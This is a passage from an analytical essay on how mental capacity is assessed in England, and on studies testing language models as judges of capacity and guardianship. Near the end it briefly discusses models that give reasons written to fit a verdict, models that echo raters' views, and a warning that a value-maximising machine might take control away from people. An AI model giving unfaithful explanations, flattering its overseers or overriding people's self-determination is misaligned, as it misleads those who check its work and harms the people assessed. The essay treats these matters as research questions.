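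Community Care's *Services failed man with brain injury who took his own life* describes an earlier Somerset case, that of Tom, whose brain was injured in a car crash more than 20 years before his death. He had long-standing problems with mobility, mental health and drugs or alcohol, and people had exploited him financially. He became homeless, and he killed himself in June 2014, aged 43. The Somerset Safeguarding Adults Board (2016) asked every service that had dealt with him whether it had assessed his capacity to make decisions about his welfare. His sister told BBC News, in *'Somerset agencies failed' man with brain injury*, that there had been a "lack of knowledge of brain injury". Tom's injury may not have had the same effect as EVR's, but staff who don't know the pattern exists have no reason to look beyond a good interview.

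The research on the paradox is thinner than much confident professional writing suggests. Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results and found 28 relevant documents. Six of the seven case studies dated from before 2000. Apart from the texts that coined the terms, only two academic publications named the paradox, and both were position articles arguing for a change in practice. Three of the four news articles that named it derived from one of those two, as did a briefing for a House of Commons debate. Newstead and colleagues don't doubt that such patients exist or that ordinary tests can miss them. But this literature doesn't show how common they are among people who neglect themselves, and an assessor who expects to find the paradox in every articulate client will often be wrong.

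### A record of past choices

If an interview can mislead, the assessor needs other evidence, most obviously what the person has done before. Conduct is better evidence than explanation both for the man who hands over £50 and for the man who explains why he should keep his rent money and then spends it.

A list of someone's bad decisions can be mistaken for a list of symptoms. Suppose two women with leg ulcers, Ann and Joan, have not opened the door to the district nurse for weeks. Ann says each time that she wants the dressing changed and will be in on Tuesday. Joan says she would rather live with the ulcer than have the nurse visit. Their conduct and the state of their legs are the same, but only Ann's conduct conflicts with what she says she wants. An assessor who treats Joan's missed visits as evidence that she lacks capacity is applying an outcome test to each one.

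Ann's record is ambiguous too. She may say yes to end the conversation, or because she is ashamed of the state of her flat. She may lack willpower, like most people who give up a diet. Repetition doesn't necessarily resolve this. Suppose the assessor starts by thinking it 20% likely that Ann can't use the information, and that people who can't use it miss 80% of the visits they agree to, while people who can use it miss 30%. One missed visit raises the probability to 40%, and four in a row raise it to about 93%. But if capable people who agree only out of politeness also miss 80%, and Ann might be one of them, no number of missed visits can help the assessor tell whether she is being polite or can't use the information.

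The assessor therefore has to find out why the plan fails. The assessor can ask Ann afterwards, but *Executive function practice guidance*, a note for social care staff, warns that some people with impaired executive function can't explain the mismatch and keep saying "I don't know", or avoid the question. Embarrassed people do that too. The assessor can learn more by changing the conditions, for instance by telephoning Ann on Tuesday morning or sending a carer she trusts with the nurse. If she then opens the door, she probably meant what she said but could not bring it to mind in time. The reminder is also the kind of practical help that the Act requires before anyone finds that she lacks capacity. If she answers the telephone and says she doesn't want the nurse, the assessor learns that her earlier yes was not her decision, and has to assess the refusal itself.

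Assessors need to take particular care with records of harm because of outcome bias. Suppose two men each leave a pan on the hob one evening in ten, and only one of them has a fire. The fire is not evidence of how he decides, but Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that an assessor who knows about it will think less of his judgement. Case files make this worse because staff record the evening of the fire but not the nine when he turned off the hob. The assessor should count how often he failed to do what he intended, and try to find out how often he succeeded.

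### Guidance and the courts

Neither the Act nor the Code of Practice uses the phrase "executive capacity", but judges have recognised the idea. Community Care Inform's guide for social workers, *The frontal lobe paradox, executive dysfunction and the Mental Capacity Act*, places the problem mainly under using or weighing information, although courts have confirmed that understanding can be relevant too. The guide draws on what it calls limited case law and advises assessors to probe a person's answers, observe the person in real situations and gather evidence from family and other professionals. One assessment may not be enough, because the assessor may have to show that the person was repeatedly unable to bring the relevant information to mind when they needed it.

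That demanding standard keeps the inquiry on the process. Some local guidance is looser. Both *Executive function practice guidance* and *Executive function and mental capacity practice considerations* (2025) state that repeated decisions that look unwise could be evidence of executive dysfunction. Both notes are about people who can't carry out a plan, which narrows the statement, but a hurried reader could apply it to Joan.

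Another set of staff guidance, Trix's *The Mental Capacity Assessment*, forbids staff to use historical capacity assessments to judge current capacity. A new assessor can still consider what a track record of missed visits means now, because missed visits are facts, not someone else's earlier judgement about a different decision.

In a case that 39 Essex Chambers reported in October 2025, an expert, Dr Ince, found that a woman known as AW could not effectively use and weigh information in response to specific triggers, which he linked to trauma and neurodevelopmental disorders. With support, she could mostly avoid these episodes, and any that occurred would be short. He did not think she lacked capacity to make decisions about contact with other people in general, but he thought there was enough evidence, on an interim basis, to rebut the presumption of capacity for the predictable episodes.

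This approach restricts AW far less than a general finding of incapacity would, but somebody must still judge, in the moment, whether she has been triggered or is simply doing something they dislike. The evidence is strongest when an expert has already identified the triggers from episodes that her supporters can describe.

Staff sometimes get this right. In a review that Preston-Shoot and colleagues cite, a behavioural assessment found that frontal lobe damage had impaired a woman's executive functioning. When she refused to leave an unsuitable placement, professionals met, took legal advice and applied to the Court of Protection for authorisation to move her. They did not dismiss her refusal as a symptom or accept it because she could talk well, and a judge could test their evidence.

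### Who bears each mistake

Assessors who judge the choice and staff who never assess both fail to examine how the person makes decisions, but they tend to harm different people. Poole and colleagues studied older hospital patients with dementia, surrounded by professionals and relatives who wanted them somewhere safe. The people in the Safeguarding Adults Reviews were more isolated. Of these, 47% lived alone, 73% came to harm in their own homes, and self-neglect was most common in middle age. Weakening the presumption of capacity for everyone might have prompted someone to assess Peter sooner, but it would also have made it easier to move a ward patient like Mr Collier, who lost his home after putting off a decision about sheltered housing.

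Published reviews contain far more about cases where staff did not intervene than about cases where staff wrongly overruled someone, largely because of the law. A board can be legally required to investigate a death. But a person wrongly found to lack capacity usually ends up alive in a care home with their physical needs met, and no one investigates unless they or someone close to them complains. Mr Collier's unhappiness is on record only because researchers visited him three months later.

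The reviewed cases are also a tiny and unusual group. Boards completed about 163 reviews a year, while English councils opened 185,270 safeguarding enquiries in 2024–25, according to 39 Essex Chambers. That is roughly one review for every 1,100 enquiries, and boards choose cases for review largely because they ended badly. Nobody has counted the people whom staff left alone without an assessment and who went on living as they wished. Reviewers also know the outcome, which makes it easy to see warnings that were less clear at the time. A missing assessment is a failing, but it doesn't prove that an assessor would have found incapacity, or that intervening would have saved the person; Peter, for example, died after he had moved into a care home.

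Figures on the opposite harm are no better. The Social Care Institute for Excellence, which promotes good practice in care, analysed inspections of English councils and found that 67% of those inspected needed to improve how they authorise deprivations of liberty (The Care Home Environment's *SCIE urges action on Mental Capacity Act reform*). The most common problem was a failure to process requests lawfully or on time. That leaves people confined without the legal safeguards they are owed, but many of them may well lack capacity, so the figure doesn't measure how often assessors wrongly overrule someone.

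Some of these mistakes appear even in the Safeguarding Adults Reviews. One agency recorded that a person "was deemed to not have capacity" and that a full test "was not necessary" because the person was on the way to hospital. Other reviewers found that doctors had authorised hidden medication without any record of a capacity assessment. These cases came to light because something else had gone wrong. Boards could look for more, since the Care Act lets them review any case involving an adult with care needs, including cases where the person survived and objected to being kept safe.

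## AI systems tried as judges of capacity

Human assessors sometimes judge the choice rather than the person's ability to make it, and sometimes never assess the person at all. A language model, a program that generates text in answer to a prompt, could at least be used to assess every patient with the same questions, whether they agree or refuse. Researchers have begun to test whether such models' verdicts are correct, but so far mostly on cases in which nobody's choice is in dispute.

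### 234 Turkish cases

In July 2026 doctors at a hospital in Ordu, Turkey, published a direct test. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, used the files of 234 adults whom civil courts had referred to the hospital between 2018 and 2024. Nearly half had dementia and about a fifth had an intellectual disability. A board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology, had examined each person and recommended one of five outcomes under the Turkish Civil Code:

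- Article 405: guardianship for someone who, because of mental illness or deficiency, cannot manage their affairs, needs continuous care or endangers others.
- Article 406: guardianship for someone whose addiction, extravagance or way of life threatens to impoverish them or their family.
- Article 408: guardianship at the person's own request, because old age, disability, inexperience or serious illness leaves them unable to manage.
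- Article 429: a legal adviser for major transactions, such as selling a house or borrowing money.
- No guardianship.

The board's recommendations were the reference standard, meaning the judgments treated as correct when scoring a tool. They are expert opinions, and the court makes the final decision.

Two forensic specialists turned each file into a short vignette without seeing the board's conclusion. Each vignette gave the person's medical history, diagnoses, medication, examination findings, a score for coping with daily activities and a Mini-Mental State Examination score for the 29% who had one. The specialists left out phrases that would reveal the conclusion, such as a statement that the person needed continuous protection. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each received every vignette with the text of the four articles, and had to choose one outcome and justify it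 briefly. The table shows how often each model matched the board.

| Board's recommendation | Cases | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 405 (mental illness or deficiency) | 154 | 150 | 147 | 143 |
| Article 406 (addiction, extravagance) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Article 408 (old age, serious illness; own request) | 27 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Article 429 (legal adviser) | 18 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
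| No guardianship | 34 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| All cases | 234 | 193 (82.5%) | 202 (86.3%) | 186 (79.5%) |

The differences between the three models were not statistically significant. Even the best score is less impressive than it looks, because the board recommended Article 405 so often that a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65.8%.

A program that used only diagnoses would have done better still. The board chose Article 405 for 102 of the 112 people with dementia and 23 of the 24 with moderate or severe intellectual disability. It chose a legal adviser for 9 of the 12 with mild intellectual disability, and no guardianship for 24 of the 39 with no documented diagnosis. If these groups don't overlap, a program that gave each group its usual answer and put everyone else under Article 405 would have matched the board in 78 to 80% of cases, about as often as Claude 4.5 Sonnet.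 This comparison favors the program, since its rules come from the answers it is scored on. But it shows that a pure status test could come close to the models' scores, so high agreement with this board is weak evidence of careful assessment.

The models did pick up something beyond the obvious facts. Dementia, age and the daily-living score together predicted fairly well whom the board would place under Article 405. When Aydogan and colleagues added ChatGPT's answer, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen person who received the recommendation above one who did not.)

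### Guardianship without a request

The models did worst on the 27 people who the board thought should have a guardian at their own request, under Article 408. The models usually put them under Article 405 instead, which would impose full guardianship. Aydogan and colleagues call this a clinically, ethically and legally significant failure. They suggest that the models emphasize diagnoses and impaired function more than the abilities a person still has.

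That would be closer to a status test than a process test, although diagnosis may matter less than they suggest. Fourteen of the 27 had no documented diagnosis, so at least 6 of the 19 people ChatGPT got wrong had none, and the same is true of Gemini. If the models placed most of those people under Article 405, they must have inferred mental illness or deficiency from how badly the person was coping. The hospital team who treated Mrs Carter's trouble with a kettle as firm evidence about her capacity made a similar leap.

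Article 408 also requires that the person has asked for a guardian, but the specialists left this out of the vignettes because the court files did not record it consistently. A model that followed the article closely therefore had good reason to reject it. Aydogan and colleagues think that the missing fact and the models' weakness both contributed. The results for Article 429 support this view, since appointing a legal adviser does not depend on a request and ChatGPT and Claude still matched the board in only 3 of 18 cases. Researchers could measure the effect of the missing fact by adding an invented request to the same vignettes.

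The models agreed with the board on at least 31 of the 34 people it left without a guardian, so they were not simply erring on the side of protection. They did worst on people who could manage some things but not others, for whom an assessment matters most.

About a month later, Aydogan and colleagues ran all 234 cases again, and each model repeated at least 94% of its answers. This consistency may be an advantage over human assessors, who often disagree with one another, but it also means that a model repeats its mistakes. Nobody tested whether the answers would change if the same facts were worded differently.

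The safety check in the study caught few of the errors. Reviewers looked for recommendations of Article 405 that lacked a clear justification or ignored milder options, and flagged 4 of the 702 answers. The three models gave 59 wrong answers on the Article 408 cases, most of them recommending Article 405. The reviewers rated the models' written reasons, and 84% met their standard. A model can evidently write an adequate justification for the wrong outcome, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a person to check its work.

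Two forensic specialists also reviewed 60 cases, first alone and later with a model's recommendation. They revised their initial opinion in 13.3% of cases when working alone and in 6.7% with the model. Aydogan and colleagues cautiously interpret the lower rate as a sign of greater consistency. It could equally mean that the specialists deferred to the model, or that they remembered the cases, since the assisted review always came second.

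### Vignettes without a decision

The study has a more basic limit as a test of capacity in the English sense because its vignettes describe patients but contain no decision. The example that Aydogan and colleagues print is of a woman of 72 who has had Alzheimer's disease for five years. She scores 17 out of 30 on the memory test and 45 out of 100 for daily living, and a psychiatrist has found her insight and judgment impaired. The vignette does not mention anything she wants to do, so an assessor applying the Mental Capacity Act would have no decision for which to assess her capacity.

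The case therefore included no refusal, so the study cannot show whether the models would have counted one against her. The specialists had also already done the hardest part of the assessment by talking to her and concluding that her judgment was impaired. English courts are wary of capacity assessments made without meeting the person. In Macpherson v Sunderland City Council (2025), the Court of Protection gave limited weight to expert evidence based only on documents, according to Karim and Hurst in *Presumption of capacity*.

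### Refusals, interviews and support needs

For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 short cases about patient autonomy, each ending in a yes-or-no question. Six concerned capacity to consent and seven concerned refusals. In one, a man of 79 with a history of heart attacks has chest pain and his wife calls an ambulance. He is distressed but knows who and where he is, and he refuses any help. The question is whether the crew should take him to hospital.

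Three models from 2024 matched the majority view of five physicians in only 22 to 27 of the 44 cases. Gemini's 22 was no better than chance. The models mostly agreed with one another, as did the physicians, so the two groups seem to have applied different principles. Mugu and colleagues then reworded the prompts until agreement stopped improving, and the scores rose to between 38 and 40. Because they scored the new prompts on the same cases, the gain shows that careful instructions can bring a model into line with one panel, but not that the agreement would carry over to new patients. They give no separate results for the cases on capacity or refusal.

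In one of their examples, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery but is not an emergency. Asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in her best interests. When the question was reworded to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", it answered no. The new wording mentioned consent and authority, the issue that the first answer had missed. Consent for a child differs from an adult's capacity, but in both cases a model can answer a question about who decides as if it were about what would be best.

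Assessors also have to interview people, and newer models have done fairly well at rating symptoms from interview transcripts. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), a trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia. Ten models read the transcripts and rated 100 possible symptoms, while 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, watched the recordings. GPT-5.1 matched the ratings agreed by three experts 72% of the time, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians.

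Clinicians and GPT-5.1 made different mistakes. When the interview did not settle whether a symptom was present, clinicians tended to record it as present or absent, while GPT-5.1 more often marked it "not assessable". That caution would suit the presumption of capacity, but the Turkish prompt did not allow it because each model had to choose one of the five outcomes. Transcripts also leave out what a clinician can see. In the schizophrenia interview, GPT-5.1 wrongly rated all nine symptoms that depend on observation. A list of symptoms also doesn't show whether the person can weigh information.

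A model's expressed caution about itself may be worth much less. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave seven models and 35 physicians and psychologists invented cases of people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. They asked how well each person functioned and whether the person needed constant or long-term help, a question that Polish disability boards use to award support. The models scored much higher than the professionals on self-reported intellectual humility, but their scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. Ratings of functioning were not significantly associated with decisions on support in either group.

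The models and physicians awarded support less often than the psychologists did. They applied "basic life needs" mainly to survival and self-care, whereas the psychologists included communication and social needs. These decisions were about benefits, but the same could happen with capacity. If a model uses "weighing" the way doctors usually do, its verdicts will reflect the doctors' view, and this will be hard to notice if the model is tested only on how well it agrees with doctors.

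### An avatar for assisted dying

Philip Nitschke, a physician who founded the campaign group Exit International, invented a device for assisted suicide and has proposed that software replace psychiatrists in deciding who has the capacity to use it. Swiss authorities consider the device incompatible with Swiss law. As he describes the test in Farrant's *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide*, the person would talk to an avatar, which would ask questions and reach a verdict. A pass would last 24 hours, after which the person would have to take the test again.

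He mainly argues that psychiatrists are inconsistent and bring their own preconceptions. The disagreements between experts in court, and the doctors who called their own assessments subjective, give him some support. But he says that nobody has independently validated the software and that he could not find a single psychiatrist who thought it a good idea. For now, he hopes to run it alongside psychiatric reviews. The software was not working when a woman became the first person to use the device, in 2024, and a Dutch psychiatrist assessed her instead, according to Futurism, a technology news site.

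In 2022, proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* reported the criteria Nitschke planned to use. A person would have to understand and retain the information about the decision, explain why they had made it, show that nobody had unduly influenced them, and pass the Mini-Mental State Examination. This is mostly a process test, but it leaves out the ability to weigh the information. A severely depressed person may meet every criterion, since they may have a good memory and be able to explain clearly why they believe they deserve to die. Undue influence is also hard to detect through a screen, and Nitschke plans to use the software with a version of the device meant for couples, for whom pressure from a partner is an obvious concern.

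People without a serious physical illness would also have to be over 50, which Nitschke describes as a requirement for "significant life experience". This age requirement is a status test, and it fits poorly with his view that a competent adult's informed decision to die can never be premature.

He proposed to check the software by comparing its verdicts with an experienced psychiatrist's and by testing whether it gives the same result twice. If psychiatrists are as unreliable as he thinks, agreement with one of them proves little, and the Turkish models show that a test can give consistent results that are often wrong. An established instrument would be a better standard, but the MacArthur treatment tool and a Swiss equivalent both presuppose a patient choosing between treatments, according to *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of such instruments and how far they apply to requests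 for assisted suicide.

### Assessments that software drafts

Social workers in England already use AI tools for a smaller part of assessments, transcribing and summarising interviews. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on these tools, one social worker said a summary had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned suicide. Some social workers had seen errors that could lead directly to harm, while others were less aware of the risks, so their checking of drafts varied widely.

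An invented symptom could do great damage in a capacity assessment. Professionals relied partly on what C had said at the bedside to argue that she could not weigh her prognosis, and a false line about suicide in someone's notes could support the same argument.

The barristers accept using AI for transcription but regard anything beyond that, such as using it to complete an assessment of capacity or best interests, as "profoundly problematic", even if a person checks the result. They add that the courts have not yet ruled on the use of AI in documents submitted to them, in particular the COP3, the form on which an assessor gives evidence of capacity to the Court of Protection. Until the courts rule, an assessor who relies on such help takes a significant legal risk, especially without disclosing it. The barristers' opinion is not legally binding.

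Transcription and drafting should be treated differently. A transcript shows what the assessor asked and what the person answered. MacDonald relied on Dr Stevens's record of C's words, though not on his opinion. Drafting software supplies the assessor's reasons. If drafting software had filled in Mrs Gardiner's form, it might have turned the consultant's bare "Yes" into a fluent paragraph about how Mrs Gardiner had weighed her options, whether or not anyone had asked her. A reviewer could then no longer tell a careful assessment from a hasty one, and an assessor who simply disliked the person's choice would find it easier to record a finding of incapacity in the language of the Act.

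### Chatbots and adults who take risks

Companies that run chatbots have millions of users they never meet, and must decide when to help them with risky choices. Their published rules determine whether to treat a user as someone entitled to choose, which is similar to judging capacity, though the rules do not call it that.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in September 2025 that it would estimate users' ages from how they use the service and give anyone who might be under 18 a more restricted version. It began introducing the system on consumer accounts in January 2026, using signs such as what time of day a person is active and how old the account is. Adults the system wrongly restricts can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

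An age limit is a status test, like the voting age. Age prediction is a rougher one, because the company has to guess the status as well. If 500 of 10,000 users were under 18, and the system restricted 90% of them and 5% of adults, it would restrict more adults (475) than minors (450). When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it also defaults to restriction, which reverses the presumption of capacity. The reversal is easier to defend here because a wrongly restricted adult temporarily loses some chatbot features, while an adult wrongly found to lack capacity can lose her home or her right to refuse surgery.

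For adults, the rules mostly depend on the kind of choice. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, a model asked for help with something legal that endangers only the user should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. This resembles the unwise-decision rule, but without an assessment of capacity. A chatbot that helps a man plan a solo winter climb usually can't tell whether he understands the danger, and it can't visit him at home to find out. Staff who leave a self-neglecting man alone without an assessment also assume that he has capacity, though they could have checked.

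Suicide falls under a different kind of rule. OpenAI said in 2025 that by default ChatGPT should not give instructions for it, even to adults. That rule depends only on what the user asks for, so it would apply equally to a dying woman with full capacity and to a man in a passing crisis. It is still not an outcome test of capacity, because a company that declines to help has not judged the person's mind or taken a decision away from them.

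## Whether an AI judge would test the choice instead of the process

A language model told to apply section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act could still end up using an outcome test, as some clinicians do. The Turkish study couldn't have detected this, because its vignettes contained no choices. There are several arguments that a model would do this, some much better than others.

### Learning from human verdicts

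Developers train a language model on a large amount of text, then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers. Someone adapting it to assess capacity would probably train it further on past assessments, or at least keep the version that agreed with those assessments most often. If past assessors partly judged the choice, the model would learn to do the same.

Scoring an AI judge on its agreement with a human panel can favor a model that tests the choice instead of the process. In an invented example, a panel has assessed 200 patients, of whom 100 refused treatment and 100 accepted it. In each group, 20 patients cannot weigh the information. The panel is suspicious of refusals, so it finds incapacity in all 20 of the incapable refusers and in 15 capable ones. Among the patients who accepted, it identifies only 10 of the 20 who lack capacity. A model that assessed everyone correctly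 would disagree with the panel about 25 patients and score 87.5%. A model that had learned the panel's bias against refusals could score 100%, and a developer who trusted the scores would choose it.

Researchers already adjust models in a similar way. Mugu and colleagues reworded their prompts to match the physicians' answers, which would have raised the scores even if the physicians had been wrong. Wodziński and colleagues found a mismatch between ratings of functioning and decisions on support in both models and professionals. The models may have learned it from human writing, but the study didn't trace its source.

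The argument has two weaknesses. Models are also trained on the Act, the Code and judgments such as MacDonald's, so a model could have learned the unwise-decision rule as well as the habit of breaking it. The size of the inherited error also depends on how often human assessors judge the choice instead of the process, which nobody has measured well.

### Values and skill

A developer might try to avoid human verdicts by using patients' behaviour instead. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from how they behave, and a program that knew what a patient wanted could check whether her choice served it. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough for this check.

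They explain behaviour by two things nobody can see, the person's values and a "planner" that turns those values into actions with whatever skill or error the person has. They prove that for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the values are.

Suppose the 80-year-old woman can only choose between surgery and going home, and she goes home. At least three explanations fit her choice.

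| What she values most | How she turns values into choices | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Time at home | Picks the option that serves her values | Goes home |
| A longer life | Picks the option that defeats her values | Goes home |
| A longer life | Turns down surgery whatever her values are | Goes home |

She is good at pursuing her values only in the top row. In the middle row both her values and her planner are reversed, and the two reversals cancel out. If *R* is her values and *p* her planner, then *p*(*R*) is what she does. The reversed planner −*p* does with any values what *p* would do with the opposite values, so

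−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

Watching her for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and that observer still can't tell the explanations apart. If she also turns down a hip replacement, all three explanations can be extended to cover it.

They argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. The reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original, and an absurd one, such as that she has no values and merely acts, is among the simplest. They also conjecture that any sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. This isn't certain, since a sensible account of a person could be very long and still be the shortest one that fits. The theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

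Anyone who judges competence from choices therefore has to add an assumption that no observation can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer who assumes that everyone with a curable tumour wants to live longer will judge the woman who goes home incompetent, while one who assumes that people usually know how to get what they want will judge her competent. Banner came to a similar conclusion about weighing. The theorem also implies that better data and more computing power don't remove the need for an assumption. A model trained on the choices of millions of patients would still rely on one, and its developers might not know what it was.

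The theorem supports the process test, as one of their examples shows. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he must hold the one hand that beats hers. Her choice is the same in both cases, but someone who could see whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's manner would know which explanation was right.

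An assessor who interviews a patient is likewise trying to see how the patient decides, but speech is behaviour too, so strictly the theorem also covers the interview. The assessor has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is a much weaker assumption than assuming that a woman of 80 ought to want surgery, and it applies equally to patients who accept treatment and those who refuse it.

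Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a machine built to serve people's values as well as possible would do better by taking control away from anyone who pursues their own values imperfectly. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. The Mental Capacity Act lets a person with capacity pursue their own values badly, but a machine built this way would have no reason to let them.

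### How rational models expect people to be

Any judge needs an assumption, so it matters which one a language model would make. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models, the latest from 2024, to predict how people choose between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The researchers had real people's answers to thousands of these problems.

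When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that pays most on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual choices was 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions about monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

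In another task, the models saw which set of objects a person had picked and had to infer what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People also tend to interpret others' choices as rational, even though their own often aren't.

These two results have opposite implications for judging capacity. In the gambling task everyone had the same goal, money, so a choice that didn't follow the arithmetic looked like a mistake. A model that treated years of life the same way would not expect a heart patient to turn down a bypass that offered 13.8 years on average and accept 10 years without one. In the other task the goal was open, so an unusual choice was evidence of an unusual preference. A model that treated the woman of 80 this way would infer that she valued her time at home, and would find her capable. The results don't show which way a model would err,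 but they suggest that the error would depend on how the question was put, and that a model would often interpret other people's choices as a human assessor does.

More recent studies examine the models' own choices and don't repeat the prediction task, so they can't show whether current models still overestimate people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering choose the option with the highest expected gain unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions of preference, but often rationally on questions of belief.

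Newer models are not consistently rational, however. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. They kept the products the same but varied the surrounding text, for instance by describing the purchase as a treat or as an ordinary practical one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the text suggested pleasure, and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect. The wording of case notes might affect a verdict in a similar way. For example, staff had heard that Mrs Friar's home was "like a madhouse", and including that phrase might change a model's judgment of her capacity, though Sun and colleagues didn't test anything of this kind.

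### Outcome bias and verdicts on other people

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of outcome bias in language models, although one would be easy to run. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a collection of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, includes Baron and Hershey's bypass case. People rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average when the patient survived and 0.88 when the patient died. A researcher could give a model the same two versions and compare its gap with the human one.

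The nearest evidence is indirect. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models' own decisions are especially sensitive to outcomes, above all bad ones, but a model that reacts strongly to its own losses does not necessarily blame other people for theirs. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight well-known biases, not including outcome bias, and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

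One bias they did test, overattribution, may matter more for capacity. It is the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and ignore their circumstances. In their example, a well-qualified job candidate seems irritable and disengaged, and the biased response is to judge the candidate a poor fit without asking if something is wrong. The surgeon who saw Luke lose his temper on an early ward round could have made this mistake. Adding detail to the prompt reduced most of the eight biases, by up to 14.9%, but made overattribution worse by up to 8.8%. A longer case file might therefore make a model more likely to attribute a refusal to the patient's condition and less likely to consider the time of day.

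Models also judge people they have never heard from. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude using a privacy-preserving tool. In some, the assistant labelled people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping the user work out what they valued. Severe distortions of this general kind were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up more often to the conversations the researchers flagged than to conversations in general.

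This is evidence about casual advice, and a model with a statutory test in its instructions may behave differently. But the model had only the user's side of the story, just as a model that reads a ward's notes has only the ward's side. If professionals like to see their own view confirmed, as these users apparently did, a model trained on their ratings will learn to confirm it.

### Reasons written to fit a verdict

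A model's stated reasons may not reveal whether it applied an outcome test. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a person's decision, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. The distinction matters because a finding of incapacity is an explanation. An assessor who concludes that a woman refused surgery because dementia left her unable to weigh the risks is making a claim about what caused her refusal, and a model's ability to write a plausible report doesn't establish that claim.

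A model's account of its own verdict is open to similar doubt. Wang cites recent evidence that reasoning models often leave out factors that influenced their answers, and may settle on an answer before writing much of the reasoning. A report could therefore discuss the four parts of the statutory test correctly even if the model based its verdict on the person's refusal. Wang also mentions research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose results the experimenters had secretly altered.

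Wang's remedy is to test a proposed explanation in a way that someone merely inventing a plausible story would fail, for instance by withholding or swapping the outcome. In a capacity assessment, one would swap the patient's choice.

### What an auditor can do with a model

The argument that an AI judge wouldn't slide from testing the process to testing the choice rests on things people can do with a model but not with a doctor. The simplest is to ask it about the process alone. The instructions could require it to quote the patient on each of the four abilities before giving a verdict, and forbid it to comment on whether the choice is wise. Instructions do have some effect, since Bini and colleagues reduced models' biases by prompting them to make rational decisions. That prompt would suit a capacity assessor badly, because it raises the question of whose idea of rationality to apply.

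An auditor could also hide the patient's choice from the AI judge. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a paper by Christian and Mazor which, according to its title, found that "self-blinding" mitigates biases in language models. Hiding a choice would be harder than hiding a name or an age, because the patient's reasons usually reveal it. If a woman says in an interview that she would rather have a shorter time at home, for example, the reader can tell what she decided.

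There is also evidence that models can disapprove of a choice without penalising it. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has damaged their health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people in an earlier study rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models mostly chose at random and described deciding by behaviour as unfair. Turning on step-by-step reasoning tended to widen this difference.

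The models also lowered their ratings more than people did when the patient had no way of knowing the risks. This is close to what a process test requires, because the judgement then depends on what the patient understood.

However, we shouldn't expect the same restraint when a model judges capacity. A model may avoid refusing someone a kidney because the refusal looks like a punishment, whereas finding that a frightened old man cannot decide to go home looks like kindness.

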